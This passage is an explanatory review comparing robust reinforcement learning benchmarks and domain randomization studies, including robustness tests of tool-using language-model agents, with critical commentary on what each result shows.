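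M2TD3 clearly beat domain randomization only in Ant. In the other four tasks, the difference was less than two standard errors. Domain randomization had the highest average return over the grid in every task.

NR-MDP scored 10,990 in HalfCheetah against the adversary it was trained with, but −819 in the worst setting of the grid of masses and friction. Its grid score was lower than ordinary TD3's in all five tasks. Training against interference with the robot's actions evidently gave no protection against changes in mass and friction.

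Zouitine and colleagues excluded methods that learn only from the nominal environment, which have the strongest theory. They write that the results of this theoretical work "generally do not directly translate to algorithms that scale up", a judgement about the field that their experiments don't test. The suite's uncertainty sets are not rectangular, so it also can't test the theorem that an adversary gains nothing by changing the dynamics during an episode.

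### Other kinds of disturbance

*Robust Gymnasium* offers more than 60 tasks, but Gu and colleagues ran experiments on only a few, with three to five seeds. They conclude that existing methods often fall short even when only one part of the interaction between agent and environment is disturbed. For example, the OMPO method received much less reward in Ant when the wind changed and gravity varied between one and two times its normal strength.

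A lower return doesn't necessarily mean that the method failed. In this test, the disturbances were present during both training and testing, so the agent was solving a harder problem. Doubling gravity may slow down even the best possible policy. In a small tabular problem, the experimenters could compute the best achievable return and compare the agent's return with it, but nobody knows that figure for Ant.

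Another experiment compared three robust methods, RSC, ATLA and DBC, on a door-opening task in which the door's distance and handle height changed together. RSC was the steadiest. However, RSC is designed to ignore misleading correlations like this one, while ATLA is designed for corrupted observations.

Gu and colleagues also asked a large language model to alter an Ant agent's observations, given the current observation and reward. This lowered the return of an agent trained with PPO more than uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8 did, even though they restricted the language model to the same range.

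*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and broader comparison. It tested 14 robust and six standard algorithms under 220 disturbances, with five training seeds and 20 test episodes per condition. On a scale where 0 and 100 are reference returns for each task, the robust methods led by 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances and by 5.1 under the strongest. Both groups' scores also fell, so the smaller lead doesn't necessarily mean that robust training loses its effect. For example, if scores of 60 and 49.7 both fell by half, the lead would also drop from 10.3 to about 5.1.

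The type of disturbance a method targets did not reliably predict where it did best. SAC with domain randomization did best under changed dynamics, as expected, but also under delayed actions. A PPO agent trained against corrupted observations did best under both corrupted observations and disturbed actions. Chen and colleagues then combined several disturbances, and the strongest online and offline methods both fell below half of their undisturbed scores.

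These scores are averages over disturbances, not worst cases. The algorithms also differ in their base learners, training procedures and training budgets. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gains partly reflect the strength of the base learner.

### Wider training ranges

In domain randomization, a wide range of constants seems safer because it is more likely to include those of the real environment. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, tested whether it is safer on 18 simulated control tasks. They trained PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model, either without randomization or with one of four ranges. Each range covered mass, damping, motor strength, friction and the length of body parts. They then tested the policies in 15 environments with constants close to the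 nominal values and 15 with constants further from them.

Randomization often helped, but widening the range didn't reliably help more. Near the nominal environment, training with the narrowest range often beat training without randomization, and wider ranges could reduce the gain. The two widest ranges covered all the test conditions in the shifted environments, but they didn't consistently beat the two narrower ones. In a task where a robotic finger spins an object, training with the narrowest range did well in shifted environments entirely outside that range.

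Hamed and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A wider range covers more environments but makes learning harder and gives the agent less experience in each region. The percentages below, calculated from their published ranges, measure how thinly that experience spreads. Each is the share of training environments in which all five constants fall within the test ranges.

| Training range | Mass, relative to nominal | Share near nominal | Share in shifted test range |
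|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85 to 1.15 | 100% | 0% |
| Moderate | 0.80 to 1.20 | 15% | 0.2% |
| Broad | 0.70 to 1.30 | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Extensive | 0.50 to 1.80 | 0.16% | 0.19% |

An agent trained on the extensive range spends about one episode in 600 near the nominal environment. The network can also learn from neighbouring settings, so its effective share of relevant experience is larger than that.

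The results do not contradict the tabular theory. Enlarging an uncertainty set cannot raise the best worst-case return, because the larger set still contains every model in the smaller one. A policy optimized for a wide set may therefore do worse in a given environment than one optimized for a narrow set, even with perfect planning.

The study's design may favour wide ranges, because Hamed and colleagues trained each agent six times but used only the best run for the transfer tests. If wide randomization made some runs fail, these results would not show it.

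### Language-model agents that use tools

Researchers have also applied domain randomization to language models that call software tools. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied 22 types of disturbance to 199 tasks, producing 3,522 altered versions. Across 21 models, typos and paraphrases lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Duplicate or similar tools usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points, runtime errors by about 30, and misleading tool names or descriptions by about 40. Larger models were not consistently less affected. Apart from OpenAI's o4-mini, the models have at most 32 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest current agents.

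Zhou and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion parameters on disturbed tasks. The training data included every kind of disturbance except runtime errors. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Version of the model | Undisturbed tasks | After a runtime error |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.8 | 37.1 |
| Trained on undisturbed tasks | 63.8 | 32.3 |
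| Trained on disturbed tasks | 64.3 | 41.2 |
| Trained on a mixture | 65.8 | 42.6 |

Zhou and colleagues report that training on disturbed tasks narrowed the gap between the two columns by about 27 percent, from 31.5 points to 23.1. But the gap was 23.7 points before any reinforcement learning. Training on undisturbed tasks had made the model worse at handling errors, and training on disturbed tasks mostly avoided this. Training on disturbed tasks also raised accuracy after an error by about four points compared with the original model.

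The model trained on disturbed tasks gave up less often. Failures in which it made no further tool call fell from 380 to about 240, while failures with a wrong call rose from 428 to about 460. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater persistence. The scoring rewards persistence by giving the model full credit for calling the correct tool again after any of six errors, including a refused login. In a real system, repeating a request that failed for lack of permission would rarely help.

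Training on altered requests and duplicate tools also raised accuracy on a disturbance left out of that training, misleading tool information, from 18.8 to 23.0 percent. A training set of the same size that included misleading information raised it to 30.3 percent. The reported uncertainty covers only the choice of test tasks, and repeated training runs might give different results.

### How closely the tests follow the theorems

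None of these comparisons tests a theorem's prediction, such as how quickly errors shrink with more data. Some include an algorithm derived from a theorem, while others use only the general idea of training under disturbances.

| Comparison | Score | Closest link to a theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Andam and colleagues | Lowest return over 2,328 attackers | SA-Reg's penalty comes from the similarity bound |
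| Zouitine and colleagues | Lowest return on a grid | M2TD3 and RARL share the max-min objective |
| Gu and colleagues | Return under disturbance | ATLA trains an adversary in its own MDP |
| Chen and colleagues | Average return over disturbances | RFQI uses a robust Bellman update |
| Hamed and colleagues | Return in 15 environments | None |
| Zhou and colleagues | Accuracy on altered tasks | None |

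Robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), from Panaganti and colleagues, comes closest to a test of the theory in a large environment. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of offline methods, the family that includes RFQI did worse under changed dynamics than the strongest family, which trains on futures generated by a learned model. A high score for RFQI would still be hard to interpret, because in a deterministic simulator the method amounts to ordinary learning with a smaller discount factor.

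A more informative experiment would run the same method in an environment small enough to solve exactly and in a large one. Few studies do this, and none of the six comparisons in the table does. Among the methods discussed so far, IWOCS comes closest. It was tested on a windy grid and on robot tasks, but its deep version has additions, so the two tests did not use quite the same algorithm. Mandal and colleagues also had exact values for their grid, but their larger test was only a pendulum.

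### Competing explanations for weak results

Approximation error may cause low scores, but a policy network that is too small cannot explain every case. All the methods in RRLS used the same policy architecture. In HalfCheetah, domain randomization found a policy with a worst return of 2,211, while RARL's was −212, so the network could represent a much better policy than the one RARL found. Errors in the value network may still have pushed RARL's training toward a worse policy.

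Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, emphasise optimisation more. They argue that learned adversaries only approximate the solution to an intractable problem and leave blind spots, which can make training unstable or policies too cautious. Their method more often samples the environments that are worst for the current policy, and uses a separate network to steer training episodes towards bad outcomes. They report better results than other robust methods, including under dynamics outside the training range. The learning curves in RRLS also suggest a problem with optimisation, since RARL in Walker stabilised only near the end of its 5 million steps.

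Chen and colleagues found that most offline robust methods scored close to their base algorithms, whereas online methods often gained much more. They suggest that fixed data sets may cover too little of the experience relevant to the disturbances, which is plausible. But they point out that offline methods use cautious updates to avoid overestimating values, which could limit the gains even with better data.

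An agent may also have trained for the wrong uncertainty set, as NR-MDP did in RRLS. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* notes that the set's shape and the rectangularity assumption strongly affect how realistic the worst case is and how cautious the policy becomes. The size of a disturbance can be a poor guide to its effect. In a test by Chen and colleagues, a robot that acts on camera images kept only a third of its performance when the images were blurred. Changing their brightness altered the images about seven times as much but had almost no effect on performance. An uncertainty set based on how much the image changes would rank brightness as the greater threat.

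In RRLS, RARL's adversary can change the constants during a training episode, but they stay fixed during testing. RARL's low score in HalfCheetah could therefore come from unstable training, from preparing for a harder problem than the one tested, or from both.
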